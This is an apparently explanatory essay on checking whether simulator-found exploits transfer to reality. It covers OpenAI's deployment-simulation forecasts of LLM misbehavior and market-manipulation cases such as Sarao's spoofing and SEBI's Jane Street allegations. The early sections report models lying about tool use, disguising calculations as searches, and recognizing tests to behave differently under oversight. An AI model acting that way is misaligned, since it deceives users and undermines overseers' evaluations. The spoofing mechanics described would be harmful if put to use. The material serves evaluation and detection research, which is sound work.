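For language models, the real system is a large number of conversations with users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method OpenAI uses to predict how a new model will behave in those conversations before releasing it. The researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write another. A language model then counts how often the new replies contain misbehavior, such as invented facts or lies about using a tool. After the release, the researchers count the same things in real conversations.

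The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4. OpenAI registered them before the model's release in March 2026, so nobody could adjust them to fit the results. The team improved the simulation and amended the forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It also made retrospective forecasts for three earlier releases.

In 13 cases, a kind of misbehavior rose or fell in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation had correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble for earlier models, was right in 7 (54%).

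Those 13 cases come from three releases. Only four are from GPT-5.4; of these, the simulation got all four right and the usual test got two. Across changes of every size, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. These results are a better guide to practical use because nobody knows before a release which changes will be large.

The simulation was less good at forecasting exact rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with its web browser while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about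 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release. The users and the model were the same as in reality, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The same test works for any simulator of a system that is already running, including a market simulator run with familiar trading strategies.

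### Tools that change the world

The method is harder to use when the model can act. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over the internet. The result of each action depends on the state of the outside world at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to a coding agent. Another model compared a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original record of the task, a copy of the files from that time, examples of past responses and read-only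 access to network services. This raised the rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is impressive, but the judge was a language model of the same generation as the simulator, and it may have missed errors they share. A convincing response can also be false in a way that matters. If an agent tries to delete a company's backups, for instance, an error message and a confirmation could both look plausible, but the real system would have returned only one of them.

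Outside researchers face a further difficulty because they cannot see private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically within a factor of three of the real rates. But for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which give little evidence of how an agent behaves during a long task.

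Deployment simulation is also a poor way to find rare failures. According to OpenAI, it cannot measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A harmful strategy that an optimizer found after millions of attempts may be much rarer than that in ordinary use, until somebody deliberately uses it. The method can estimate how often a model will do harm by itself, but a developer still needs a deliberate search to find the harmful strategies it is capable of.

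### Agents that recognize a test

Unlike cars and simple trading programs, language models may recognize that they are in a test and behave differently because of it. The result can then be wrong even if the simulator is accurate in every detail that affects the outcome.

A simulation can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent would manipulate prices in reality. Suppose an agent recognizes 60% of simulated markets as tests and never manipulates prices in those, but manipulates in 10% of the rest. The measured rate would be 4%, although the true rate is 10%. Another agent might treat an obviously artificial market as a game and manipulate freely, but obey the law with real money. An analyst would report an exploit that the agent would not use in reality.

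Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable different tests are. They showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test. Separately, they checked how often the reasoning the model wrote while working mentioned how somebody might be checking or scoring it.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 5.4% | 0.12% |
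| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for secretly pursuing other goals | Almost 100% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on a task | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public programming test | 100% | 29% |

The model correctly identified almost every traditional test, often from simple clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The simulated deployments looked like real use because they began with real conversations. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one during a task, or may notice it without changing its behavior. But the reasoning shows that GPT-5.2 often thought about oversight while taking the tests.

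An analyst testing a language-model agent in a simulated market can remove obvious clues that the market is simulated, such as a company called "Stock A" or a price that starts at exactly 100. Running the same market with and without these clues also helps. If the agent manipulates the market much more often in one version, the result depends on what the agent believes about its situation, and the rate from either version alone is unreliable. An agent that gives no sign of recognizing a test may still have recognized it, because its written reasoning may leave things out.

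### When the exploit fails to transfer

A failed trial is weaker evidence against an exploit than it seems. Fremont and colleagues tested two unsafe cases on the track. One of them led to a collision in one run, but the car stayed more than four metres away in two others. Someone who saw only those two runs might have concluded that the danger was a simulator artifact. If an exploit works in 62.5% of real trials, a single trial fails 37.5% of the time, and three in a row all fail about 5% of the time.

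The trial may also have run under different conditions from the simulation. If the platform starts half a second late, the pedestrian is in a different place when the car arrives. Fremont and colleagues therefore measured the actual conditions in some of the track runs and simulated those. This is a sensible first step after any failed transfer. If the exploit also fails in simulation under the measured conditions, the trial result is consistent with the simulator.

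Even an accurate trial of the original strategy can miss a real weakness, because an optimizer fits its strategy to the details of one simulator. Suppose an agent has learned to buy for 20 minutes and then sell. In a second market, the effect of its purchases fades within ten minutes, so the plan loses money. Buying for five minutes might still be profitable, in which case the second market has the same weakness. Somebody who wanted to exploit it would adjust the plan, so the analyst should too.

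Trying more than one candidate is also worthwhile. Khor and Weng point out that training usually ends with many versions of a program that score about equally in simulation, and that engineers often choose between them by trial and error on the real robot. They propose ranking the versions by a pessimistic score instead. This is the average score a version would get if the situations where it does badly were more common than in the simulator, up to a fixed limit.

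For example, suppose one strategy always earns €10. Another earns €13 in 90% of situations and nothing in the rest, for an average of €11.70. If the second strategy earned nothing in 30% of situations instead of 10%, it would average only €9.10. When real trials are expensive, the first strategy is better to try.

If an analyst retunes the exploit and one of 50 variants works on the real system, it may have worked by luck. That variant has to work again in new trials before it counts as a transfer.

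There is strong evidence that an exploit is a simulator artifact when an equally thorough new search in the second simulator finds nothing similar and the analyst can name the mechanism missing from the first. The sliding robots meet the second condition because the real robot has a sensor that stops the motors when it touches a wall, so no adjustment of speed or angle can bring the shortcut back.

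## Look for the strategy in the record of real markets

A trial on a real robot can settle whether an exploit transfers, but the same kind of trial in a market would usually be a crime. In the United States, spoofing carries up to 10 years in prison and wire fraud up to 20, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) with the trader Navinder Sarao. A researcher's test order would count as a spoof because the researcher would place it intending to cancel it. The people who traded at the false price would not have agreed to take part, and finding and repaying them all would be hard. A trial small enough to be harmless would show little, because ordinary price movements would hide its effect.

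Analysts can instead study enforcement cases, order and trade records, and natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for some firms but not others. A simulated exploit rests on four claims: the agent can move the price, doing so earns more than it costs, other traders respond as the simulation assumes, and a learning system would find the strategy by itself. A real case may support only some of these claims.

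### A spoofer and the crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Sarao, a London trader, with fraud, spoofing and price manipulation. He traded the E-mini, a futures contract (an agreement to trade at a set price on a later date) based on the S&P 500 share index.

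No court convicted Sarao of causing the crash. In November 2016, he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, which covered his trading from January 2009 to April 2014, and one count of spoofing on 10 March 2014. The government agreed to seek dismissal of the other 20 counts, including all ten for price manipulation. The same day, the CFTC (2016), the US futures regulator, announced a proposed civil settlement with more than $38 million in penalties and a permanent trading ban.

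One of Sarao's programs typically placed five large sell orders at least two ticks above the best offer. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders with it, usually within half a second, so that nobody was likely to accept them. Other traders saw a large supply and lowered their prices, and Sarao bought from them. He switched this program on 3,653 times and admitted making at least $9.7 million from it, or about $2,650 each time. Spoofing can earn that much even if it hardly moves the price, because a tick on the E-mini is worth $12.50 per contract and a fall of two ticks on 106 contracts would be enough.

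Both sides agreed on the $9.7 million figure in a plea, and nobody could observe what Sarao would have earned on the same days without the fake orders. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, most of a spoofer's profit would have come from the same trades even without fake orders.

Whether his orders contributed to the crash is a separate dispute. Sarao used the program about 14 times on 6 May, and its orders averaged over 20% of the sell side of the order book while it was running. Terry Hendershott, an expert for the CFTC, suggested that the resulting imbalance may have been partly responsible. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, consider this highly unlikely. They rebuilt the order book to the millisecond and tested, on several days, whether an imbalance far from the best price predicts where the price goes next. They found little or no relationship, and any effect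 was tiny. They attribute the crash to an already nervous market and a mutual fund group's sale of 75,000 contracts, which began at 2:32 p.m., about ten minutes before the sharpest fall.

Their finding also casts some doubt on how much the layered orders earned on ordinary days. It matters less for another of Sarao's methods. In that one, he placed orders for 2,000 contracts at the best price, where every trader would see them, and cancelled most within two seconds.

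Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a role for Sarao in the crash. Some trading programs may have been monitoring the deeper levels of the order book and withdrawn when they detected the imbalance, and outsiders cannot inspect those programs. An average over several days may also miss how traders react when a market is close to panic. The case is good evidence that spoofing can earn small sums repeatedly, but much weaker evidence for a simulation in which one spoofer crashes the market.

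### Bank shares and index options in India

In July 2025, India's markets regulator, SEBI, accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. The alleged scheme used options, contracts whose payoff depends on where the index closes on the day they expire. A call gains value when the index rises, and a put gains value when it falls.

The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) contains SEBI's reconstruction of 17 January 2024, the firm's most profitable day in these options.

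| | Bank shares and futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bought ₹43.7 billion | Added bets on a fall, equivalent to selling ₹321 billion of the index |
| Afternoon | Sold ₹53.7 billion | Closed some bets and let the rest expire |
| Result for the day | Lost ₹0.6 billion | Gained ₹7.3 billion |

According to SEBI, the morning purchases held the index up, so puts were too cheap and calls too expensive when the firm traded them. The afternoon sales then pushed the index down. SEBI found this pattern on 15 days, over which the firm made a total of ₹39.1 billion on the options and lost ₹2.0 billion on the shares and futures. It alleges that on three other days the firm traded aggressively in the last hour to move the closing price.

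The share trades lost money by themselves, so this is not dynamic arbitrage. The alleged profit came from options, a much larger market whose prices depend on share prices. On 17 January, options turnover was 353 times the turnover in the underlying shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the index's top banks. A simulator with only one market could not contain this exploit, however accurate its price rule was.

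The weakest part of SEBI's case is its measure of how far Jane Street moved prices. SEBI took the difference between each trade's price and the previous trade's, then added up the differences for Jane Street's trades. By this measure, Jane Street's morning purchases in ICICI Bank raised the share price by ₹1,653, and everyone else's trades lowered it by ₹1,659. The share cost about ₹990 and fell by ₹6.45 in that time.

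For example, suppose buyers bid ₹99.95 for a share and sellers ask ₹100.05. Someone sells at the lower price, the firm buys at the higher one, and this happens 1,000 times. Each purchase adds ₹0.10 to the firm's total, which reaches ₹100 although neither price has changed. We can tell from this measure that the firm paid the asking price instead of waiting for a better one, but not what the share would have cost if the firm had stayed away.

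The square-root law gives a rougher but more sensible estimate. Under this law, a large order moves the price by about σ√(Q/V), where σ is the typical daily price movement, Q is the size of the order and V is the day's volume. Jane Street's morning purchases of ICICI Bank shares and futures came to about 12% of the volume that SEBI lists for the day. If σ was 1.5%, the formula gives a price increase of about 0.5%, or ₹5. The true effect may have been larger, because the law is based mostly on orders from investors who trade patiently.

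If the whole index was 0.5% too high while the firm built its options position, the firm gained up to about ₹1.7 billion from better prices. That is more than it lost on the shares and futures, so the scheme could have made money. But this gain is less than a quarter of the day's options profit, and most of the rest may have come from a fall in bank shares that would have happened anyway. The index had already opened 3% lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank.

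Jane Street denies manipulation. It told SEBI in 2024 that the trades were meant to "manage overall delta". Delta measures how much an options position gains or loses when the index moves, and traders often buy or sell shares to offset it. SEBI rejects this explanation because the trades were large and aggressive, and the firm reversed them quickly.

Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm's lawyer argued at a tribunal hearing in October 2026 that shares in the index had risen while the firm was selling. SEBI's figures for 17 January partly support this. Of the 11 bank shares the firm traded heavily, three ended the afternoon's selling period higher, and four ended the morning's buying period lower. But a share can rise while someone is holding it down, if it would otherwise have risen further. Neither side's argument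 establishes what would have happened without the trades.

The firm also says that two earlier reviews, by the exchange and by SEBI's surveillance department, found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Both reviews covered January 2024. If the firm describes them correctly, experts looking at much the same trades reached opposite conclusions.

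The allegations remain unproven. SEBI issued an interim order without first hearing Jane Street, and the investigation is still open. The firm deposited ₹48.4 billion (about $503 million), and SEBI then lifted its trading ban, but by early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. On 21 October, the tribunal reserved its decision on whether the firm may see more of SEBI's records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). The firm wants the identities of the traders on the other side of its trades. SEBI calls them irrelevant because it does not allege collusion, but an analyst would need them to build a profit ledger.

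### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence on pricing algorithms comes from a natural experiment among German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a central database. Software that sets fuel prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used the price data to study how margins changed, meaning the difference between the pump price and the station's costs.

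No public list showed which stations used the software, so the economists inferred it from pricing behavior. For each station, they measured how often the price changed in a day, how large the changes were, and how quickly the station reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three measures showed sudden, lasting shifts at about the same time.

Margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software, but did not rise at adopters without a local competitor. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, and rose by 28% when both did. This pattern is evidence against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software just predicted demand better, because better predictions should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

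Stations that expected higher margins might have been more likely to buy the software. The economists therefore also used the adoption rate across each station's brand, since a head office's decision is less likely to depend on conditions in one town.

The design cannot show what the programs did. Two programs might keep prices high by punishing price cuts, by following each other's increases, or by rarely trying a lower price. Tran and Yu's audit can tell such explanations apart in a simulation, but it requires a copy of the market, which nobody can make of a German town. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. That delay would fit either programs that slowly learned to avoid competing or managers who gradually changed the settings. The economists never saw the software itself, so they may also have put some stations in the wrong group.

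### What the three cases support

| Claim behind the exploit | Sarao | Jane Street | German petrol stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can move the price | Yes for small moves, doubtful for a crash | Probably, but by a disputed amount | Yes, since each station sets its own price |
| It pays | Yes, though the agreed gains may include ordinary profit | Plausible but unproven | Yes, where both rivals adopted |
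| Others respond as assumed | Sarao admitted that they did | Plausible, since options prices follow the index | Yes on average, but by an unknown process |
| A learning system would find it | No evidence | No evidence | Some evidence, from the delay |

The cases provide the least evidence for the last row. Sarao chose his own methods and switched his programs on and off himself, and SEBI did not claim in its order that a learning system designed Jane Street's trades. Evidence for this part of the argument has to come from a simulation, but the cases can support the parts on which simulators are least reliable.

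A real case supports a simulated exploit only if both work in the same way. Sarao's conviction is useful evidence for a simulated strategy that profits from fake orders, but not for one that profits because a formula charges too little for large orders, even if both could be called manipulation.

### Why enforcement records mislead

Enforcement records contain only the schemes that somebody noticed. SEBI began to look at Jane Street in April 2024 after press reports about a lawsuit in which the firm accused others of using its secret Indian options strategy. Without the lawsuit, the inquiry might have started much later or not at all. Sarao spoofed for five years before prosecutors charged him.

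Some schemes are also easier to notice than others. Suppose traders run 100 crude manipulations and 100 subtle ones, and regulators detect 40% of the crude ones and 2% of the subtle ones. The record then contains 40 crude cases and two subtle ones, and a reader would wrongly conclude that subtle manipulation is rare.

Investigators also select what to study within a case. SEBI ranked Jane Street's trading days by profit from Bank Nifty options, took the top 30, kept the 19 on which options expired, and chose 17 of those for close study, plus one day from an earlier review. SEBI says it used profit only to choose a sample, not as proof of wrongdoing, but days on which the same trades lost money had little chance of being included. We therefore cannot use the total of ₹39.1 billion to estimate how much the pattern earns on an average day, for the same reason that the top score in a large search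 overstates a strategy's value.

An exploit may be missing from the record because it doesn't work, because nobody has tried it, or because those who used it weren't caught. Its absence is stronger evidence that it doesn't work if someone would probably have tried a working version and been caught. Suppose we think an exploit has a 50% chance of working. If it works, there is a 50% chance that someone has tried it and a 30% chance that regulators would have caught anyone who did, so it had a 15% chance of appearing in the record. Finding no case then lowers the probability that it works from 50% to 46%. If the chances of being tried and of being caught were both 90%, finding no case would lower it to 16%.

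A crude scheme that any trader could think of is more like the second example, while a strategy that an optimizer found after millions of attempts is more like the first, because people may never have thought of it and no regulator has been looking for it.

### Turn the exploit into a signature

An analyst with access to trading records can search them for the exploit without waiting for a prosecution. The search requires a signature, which is a list of measurable features that the exploit would leave in the data. The shortened version of the exploit from the replay tests is a good starting point because it contains only the steps that matter. The analyst should describe each step in relative terms, such as a share of trading volume, since the simulated market's prices and order sizes may be unrealistic.

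A signature for the pattern that SEBI alleges could require an account, on a single day, to

- make at least 15% of all purchases of the index's main shares over an hour or more,
- take an opposite position in options at least five times as large,
- sell at least 90% of the shares again before the close, and
- lose money on the shares and gain more on the options.

To find spoofing, an investigator would search for a large order that the trader cancels within seconds of filling a smaller order on the other side. Both searches need records that show which account placed each order. Exchanges and regulators have these records, but public data usually don't identify the account.

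Before using the signature, the analyst should check that it flags most of the exploit's successful variants in the simulator, including ones from new searches, and any similar real case that exists. For example, a spoofing signature that misses Sarao's trading on 6 May 2010 is unlikely to find a more careful spoofer.

Known patterns recur. In September 2026, SEBI acted against two related firms that it accused of distorting futures prices to profit from options on smaller, less heavily traded shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). Searching for the signature only in the Bank Nifty index would have missed them, so it is worth searching other markets where the same conditions hold.

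### Set the false-positive rate

Innocent traders sometimes match a signature. For example, a firm that hedges its options also trades shares and options in opposite directions. Because manipulation is rare, the false-positive rate (the share of innocent cases that the search flags) has to be very low.

Suppose a regulator searches the records of 1,000 accounts over 250 trading days, or 250,000 account-days. The exploit occurs on 25 of them, and the signature catches 80% of those, or 20. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the search also wrongly flags about 2,500 account-days, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the search could wrongly flag only 20 account-days, a false-positive rate of about one in 12,500.

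Requiring several features at once is the easiest way to reach such a rate. If chance alone produces each of three features 5% of the time, and the features are independent, at least two will appear together only 0.7% of the time. Assad and colleagues benefited from this by requiring two shifts out of three. The benefit is smaller when the features are related. A station that changes its price more often will probably also react faster to rivals, so one innocent cause could produce both shifts.

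To measure the rate, the analyst needs cases that are almost certainly innocent, such as days when the exploit could not make money. SEBI compared days in this way when it found that Jane Street had traded ₹107 billion of bank shares and futures on 17 January, an expiry day, against ₹22 billion the day before and ₹26 billion the day after. But hedgers also trade more when options expire, so this comparison alone would make many of them look suspicious. A better test would also compare the firm with other large options traders on the same expiry days.

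Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. If the search flags none of n independent innocent cases, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 12,500 therefore takes at least 37,500 innocent account-days with no flags. In practice it takes more, because the same firm tends to trade similarly from day to day, so its account-days are not independent. The analyst should also fix the thresholds on one year's data and measure the rate on another's. Otherwise, the thresholds may fit chance patterns in the first year's data.

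A flag shows that someone traded in the pattern, not that the trades moved the price or that the trader meant them to. To test whether they moved the price, the analyst has to compare what prices did after the flagged trades with what they did at similar times without them. If many accounts match the pattern and lose money, that is useful evidence that the exploit is unprofitable in real markets.

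Unlike an empty enforcement record, a search that flags nothing can be informative, because the analyst knows how likely the signature was to catch the exploit. If it catches 80% of cases and flags none of 250,000 account-days, the exploit probably occurs on fewer than one in 67,000 account-days. That limits how common the exploit is now, but doesn't show what would happen if someone started using it.

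## Reach a verdict and decide what to do

Most exploits pass some checks and fail others. An exploit may still work with a different learner but depend on a doubtful price rule, or it may resemble a known fraud but work only on victims who never learn. The analyst has to decide how much weight to give each result, and whoever is responsible for the market usually has to act before all the doubts are settled.

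### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | The exploit makes money with a sound price rule and with victims who can adapt, and evidence from the real system, such as a lawful trial or trading records, supports the same mechanism |
| Conditional vulnerability | The same evidence under a stated condition, and a measurement of how often that condition holds in the relevant market |
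| Simulator artifact | The analyst has identified the error, the exploit stops working after its repair while ordinary strategies still give sensible results, and an equally thorough new search finds nothing similar |
| Unresolved | Anything less, with a note of the test that would settle the question |

The manipulation cycle that Zhou, Chen and Wei found is unresolved by this standard. Theory suggests that the simulation's price rule can create profit from nothing, but they don't report repeating the search with a linear rule.

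### Put numbers on the evidence

An unresolved exploit can still be more or less likely to be real. As with the realism tests, each finding multiplies the odds that the exploit is real by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the exploit is real divided by its probability if the exploit is an artifact. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that the second probability usually matters more, because most real exploits will pass a sensible check.

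The table applies this to the manipulation cycle, starting from odds of 1 to 4. All the percentages are illustrative. "Real" includes exploits that work only under certain conditions. In a pump-and-dump, someone buys a share, drives up its price and sells to the people who follow.

| Finding | Chance if real | Chance if artifact | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
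| None yet | | | | 20% |
| A different neural network learns a similar cycle | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| The cycle relies on a price rule that theory rejects | 15% | 75% | 0.2 | 6% |
| The cycle resembles known pump-and-dump schemes | 80% | 40% | 2 | 11% |

The final odds are ¼ × 1.2 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.12, which is a probability of 0.12/1.12, or about 11%.

The ratio of 0.2 affects the final probability most and is the hardest to defend, because nobody has shown how much of the profit depends on the rule. If we use 0.5 instead, that probability is 23%.

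The resemblance to a well-known kind of fraud gets a ratio of only 2 because many artifacts would also look like a pump-and-dump. An agent that starts with cash and can trade only one share will usually make money by buying, waiting for or causing a higher price, and selling. The match may seem like stronger evidence because there are countless possible trading strategies, but Kamitani and Shirakawa explain why this reasoning is often mistaken. An observer who imagines a million equally likely outputs will treat a match as a one-in-a-million event. If the system in effect chooses among only 50, the chance of a match is one in 50, and the observer overrates the evidence by a factor of 20,000.

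Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring how often convincing results appear when the effect they are supposed to show is absent. For a market, the analyst could build several simulators with known faults in their price rules, run the search in each, and count how many of the resulting artifacts resemble real schemes.

### Don't count the same evidence twice

We can multiply these ratios only if the findings are independent once we know whether the exploit is real. Suppose a team trains ten different neural networks, all of them learn the cycle, and the team counts a ratio of 1.2 for each. The estimated probability that the exploit is real rises from 20% to 61%, although nobody has tested the price rule. If the rule is at fault and one network learns to exploit it, the next very likely will too, so the later successes add almost no evidence.

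Tsaknaki and colleagues used a different learner and a different simulated market, but their permanent impact is also nonlinear, so their result does not remove the doubt about such rules. Zhou, Chen and Wei's simplified equations are even less independent of their simulation, because the coefficients come mostly from the simulator and the trained agent. The prices they predict have a correlation of 0.62 with the simulated ones, which suggests that the equations describe the simulation fairly well. It does not show that either the equations or the simulation describes a real market.

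The British murder trial of Sally Clark, two of whose children had died, shows how serious this mistake can be. An expert witness took an estimate of how often cot death occurs in families like hers and squared it to get a 1 in 73 million chance of two such deaths. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that squaring is valid only if the deaths are independent, and that unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. It also pointed out that two murders are rare too, so the jury needed to compare how likely the deaths were under each explanation.

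The manipulation cycle has a similar problem. Its resemblance to a pump-and-dump and its reliance on a faulty price rule are probably related, because such a rule can itself reward buying, pushing up the price and selling. Suppose half of the artifacts that exploit such a rule look like a pump-and-dump, compared with a tenth of other artifacts, which gives the 40% in the table. If half of the real exploits that rely on such a rule also look like one, then once we have counted the price rule, the ratio for the resemblance is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the probability stays at about 6%.

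Ignoring dependence can also make evidence look too weak. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) works through a case in which investigators use several DNA markers to infer a person's origin. Multiplying the markers' separate likelihood ratios gives 163, but the exact calculation gives 302.

It helps to group the checks by the assumption they share and ask how likely each new result is given the earlier ones. The order of the checks also matters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which deals with arguments that an AI system is safe, notes that resolving one doubt may change the system so that another no longer applies. For example, an exploit found after the analyst repairs the price rule may not need trend followers. The analyst should therefore repair the price rule before spending months on the trend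 followers.

### Separate belief from action

An exploit that is probably an artifact can still be worth testing, but only if the result could change what people do. Suppose the manipulation cycle would cost investors $50 million if it is real and nobody acts. An 11% chance of that loss is an expected loss of about $5.4 million, more than five times the price of a $1 million test.

Suppose a new trading rule would prevent the loss but cost $10 million, and the test detects 80% of real exploits and wrongly confirms 10% of artifacts. The table shows each plan's cost in millions of dollars.

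| Plan | Cost if real | Cost if artifact | Expected cost at 11% | Expected cost at 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 0 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Introduce the rule now | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Test, and introduce the rule only if the test confirms the exploit | 19 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

If the exploit is real, testing costs $1 million and is followed by the $10 million rule in 80% of cases and the full loss in the other 20%. The average total cost is $19 million.

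Testing first is the cheapest plan at any probability between about 6% and 47%, so two analysts can disagree about whether the ratio for the price rule should be 0.2 or 0.5 and still agree to test first. The dependence between the findings matters more, because it could lower the probability to just under 6%, where testing costs slightly more than doing nothing.

The test would be worthless if the rule cost $60 million, because nobody should spend that much to prevent a loss of $50 million. It would also be worthless if a regulator had already decided to introduce the rule whatever the result.

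The cost of a needless rule is easy to underestimate because it is spread over many people. If a rule raises trading costs by 0.01% of the value traded, investors pay an extra $10 million on every $100 billion they trade. The harm from a missed weakness is harder to estimate because it grows if other traders copy the exploit, and a crash can hurt people who never traded with the manipulator.

Losses can also build up while you wait for a test. If the $50 million loss would accrue evenly over a year and the test takes three months, the expected cost of testing before acting is $4.9 million rather than $3.8 million. A cheap temporary measure, such as asking the exchange to watch for the exploit's signature, can reduce these losses.

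### Repair the simulator and search again

If the verdict is that the strategy is an artifact of the simulation, the developers should fix the error and repeat the search. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a similar loop that computer scientists use to check hardware and software designs.

A computer chip can be in far too many states to check individually, so the method groups states together. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and we want to prove that it always returns to red. If we merge green and yellow into one state called "go", the simplified light can stay in "go" forever. A run that breaks the requirement like this is called a counterexample.

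The method then checks whether the real light could do the same. The real light can't, so the counterexample is spurious, like a simulator artifact. The method splits "go" into green and yellow again, which removes the false run, and repeats the check. It stops when it finds a genuine counterexample or proves none exists. Clarke and colleagues used it on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 memory elements and found a subtle error after three rounds of refinement.

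One repair may not be enough. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains that each refinement removes one spurious path, but longer or shorter ones may remain. In a market simulator, developers might fix a loophole that rewards buying slowly and selling fast, and the next search might find another that rewards many short bursts of trading.

The comparison with market simulators breaks down in several ways:

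- The simplified design allows everything the real design can do, and some things it can't. If it has no counterexample, neither does the real design. A market simulator also leaves out things that real traders do, so an exploit may be missing from it and still work in reality.
- Clarke and colleagues can check each counterexample against the full design. Nobody has a full description of a real market.
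- Their program covers every possible run of the simplified design, while an optimizer tries only some strategies.
- Splitting a merged state never adds a false behavior. A repair to a market simulator can introduce a new error.

### Don't repair only the errors you dislike

Suppose a simulator has ten errors, five that create false exploits and five that hide real ones. If the developers look for errors only when a search finds something alarming, they may eventually repair the first five and never notice the rest. Each repair is correct, but the simulated market ends up looking safer than the real one. A team that wants to publish a dramatic exploit could introduce the opposite bias by looking for errors only when a search finds nothing.

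Trying many repairs creates a further risk. Kamitani and Shirakawa show how repeated attempts weaken evidence. If a false result has a 2% chance of looking convincing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

Similarly, a team that tries 20 unjustified changes to a simulator may well find one that makes a real exploit disappear.

Developers can reduce this risk by requiring independent evidence for each repair, such as data on how real prices respond to trades. After each repair, they should rerun ordinary strategies, earlier exploits and at least one exploit known to work. They should also record every change they tried, including the ones they dropped.

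Someone outside the team should review that record. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators issued in April 2026, calls this "effective challenge". The reviewer needs the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, but the principle applies to any simulator.

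### How good does the simulator have to be?

Engineers in other fields have standards for deciding when to trust a simulation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, bases the credibility a model needs on how much a decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The society wrote it for medical devices, but the responsible committee considers it general enough for other fields.

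*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies V&V 40 to metal plates that hold broken ribs together. In one scenario, the simulation is the only evidence for a design change. In another, engineers rely mainly on tests of physical plates, so the model has less influence on the decision. By the same logic, a market simulation that only prompts a search of trading records needs less support than one that is the sole reason for banning a trading strategy.

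The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on V&V 40 in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), who presented the guidance for the agency, explains that the assessment should start with a specific question about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. For a market, it would be better to ask whether a trader with $10 million could profit by pushing up the price of a share with a given daily volume than to ask whether the market is open to manipulation.

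The FDA also recommends that developers set a target for each kind of evidence before they collect it, explain why meeting the targets would be enough, and judge the evidence again afterward. For example, a market simulator might have to reproduce how the prices of at least ten stocks responded to real orders of the same size as the exploit's. Setting the target in advance makes it harder to relax the standard for a welcome result.

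The guidance covers models built from physical laws or known mechanisms, but not purely statistical ones. It would not cover a neural network that learns to imitate an order book, even if the developers used that network for a medical device.

### Report what the verdict depends on

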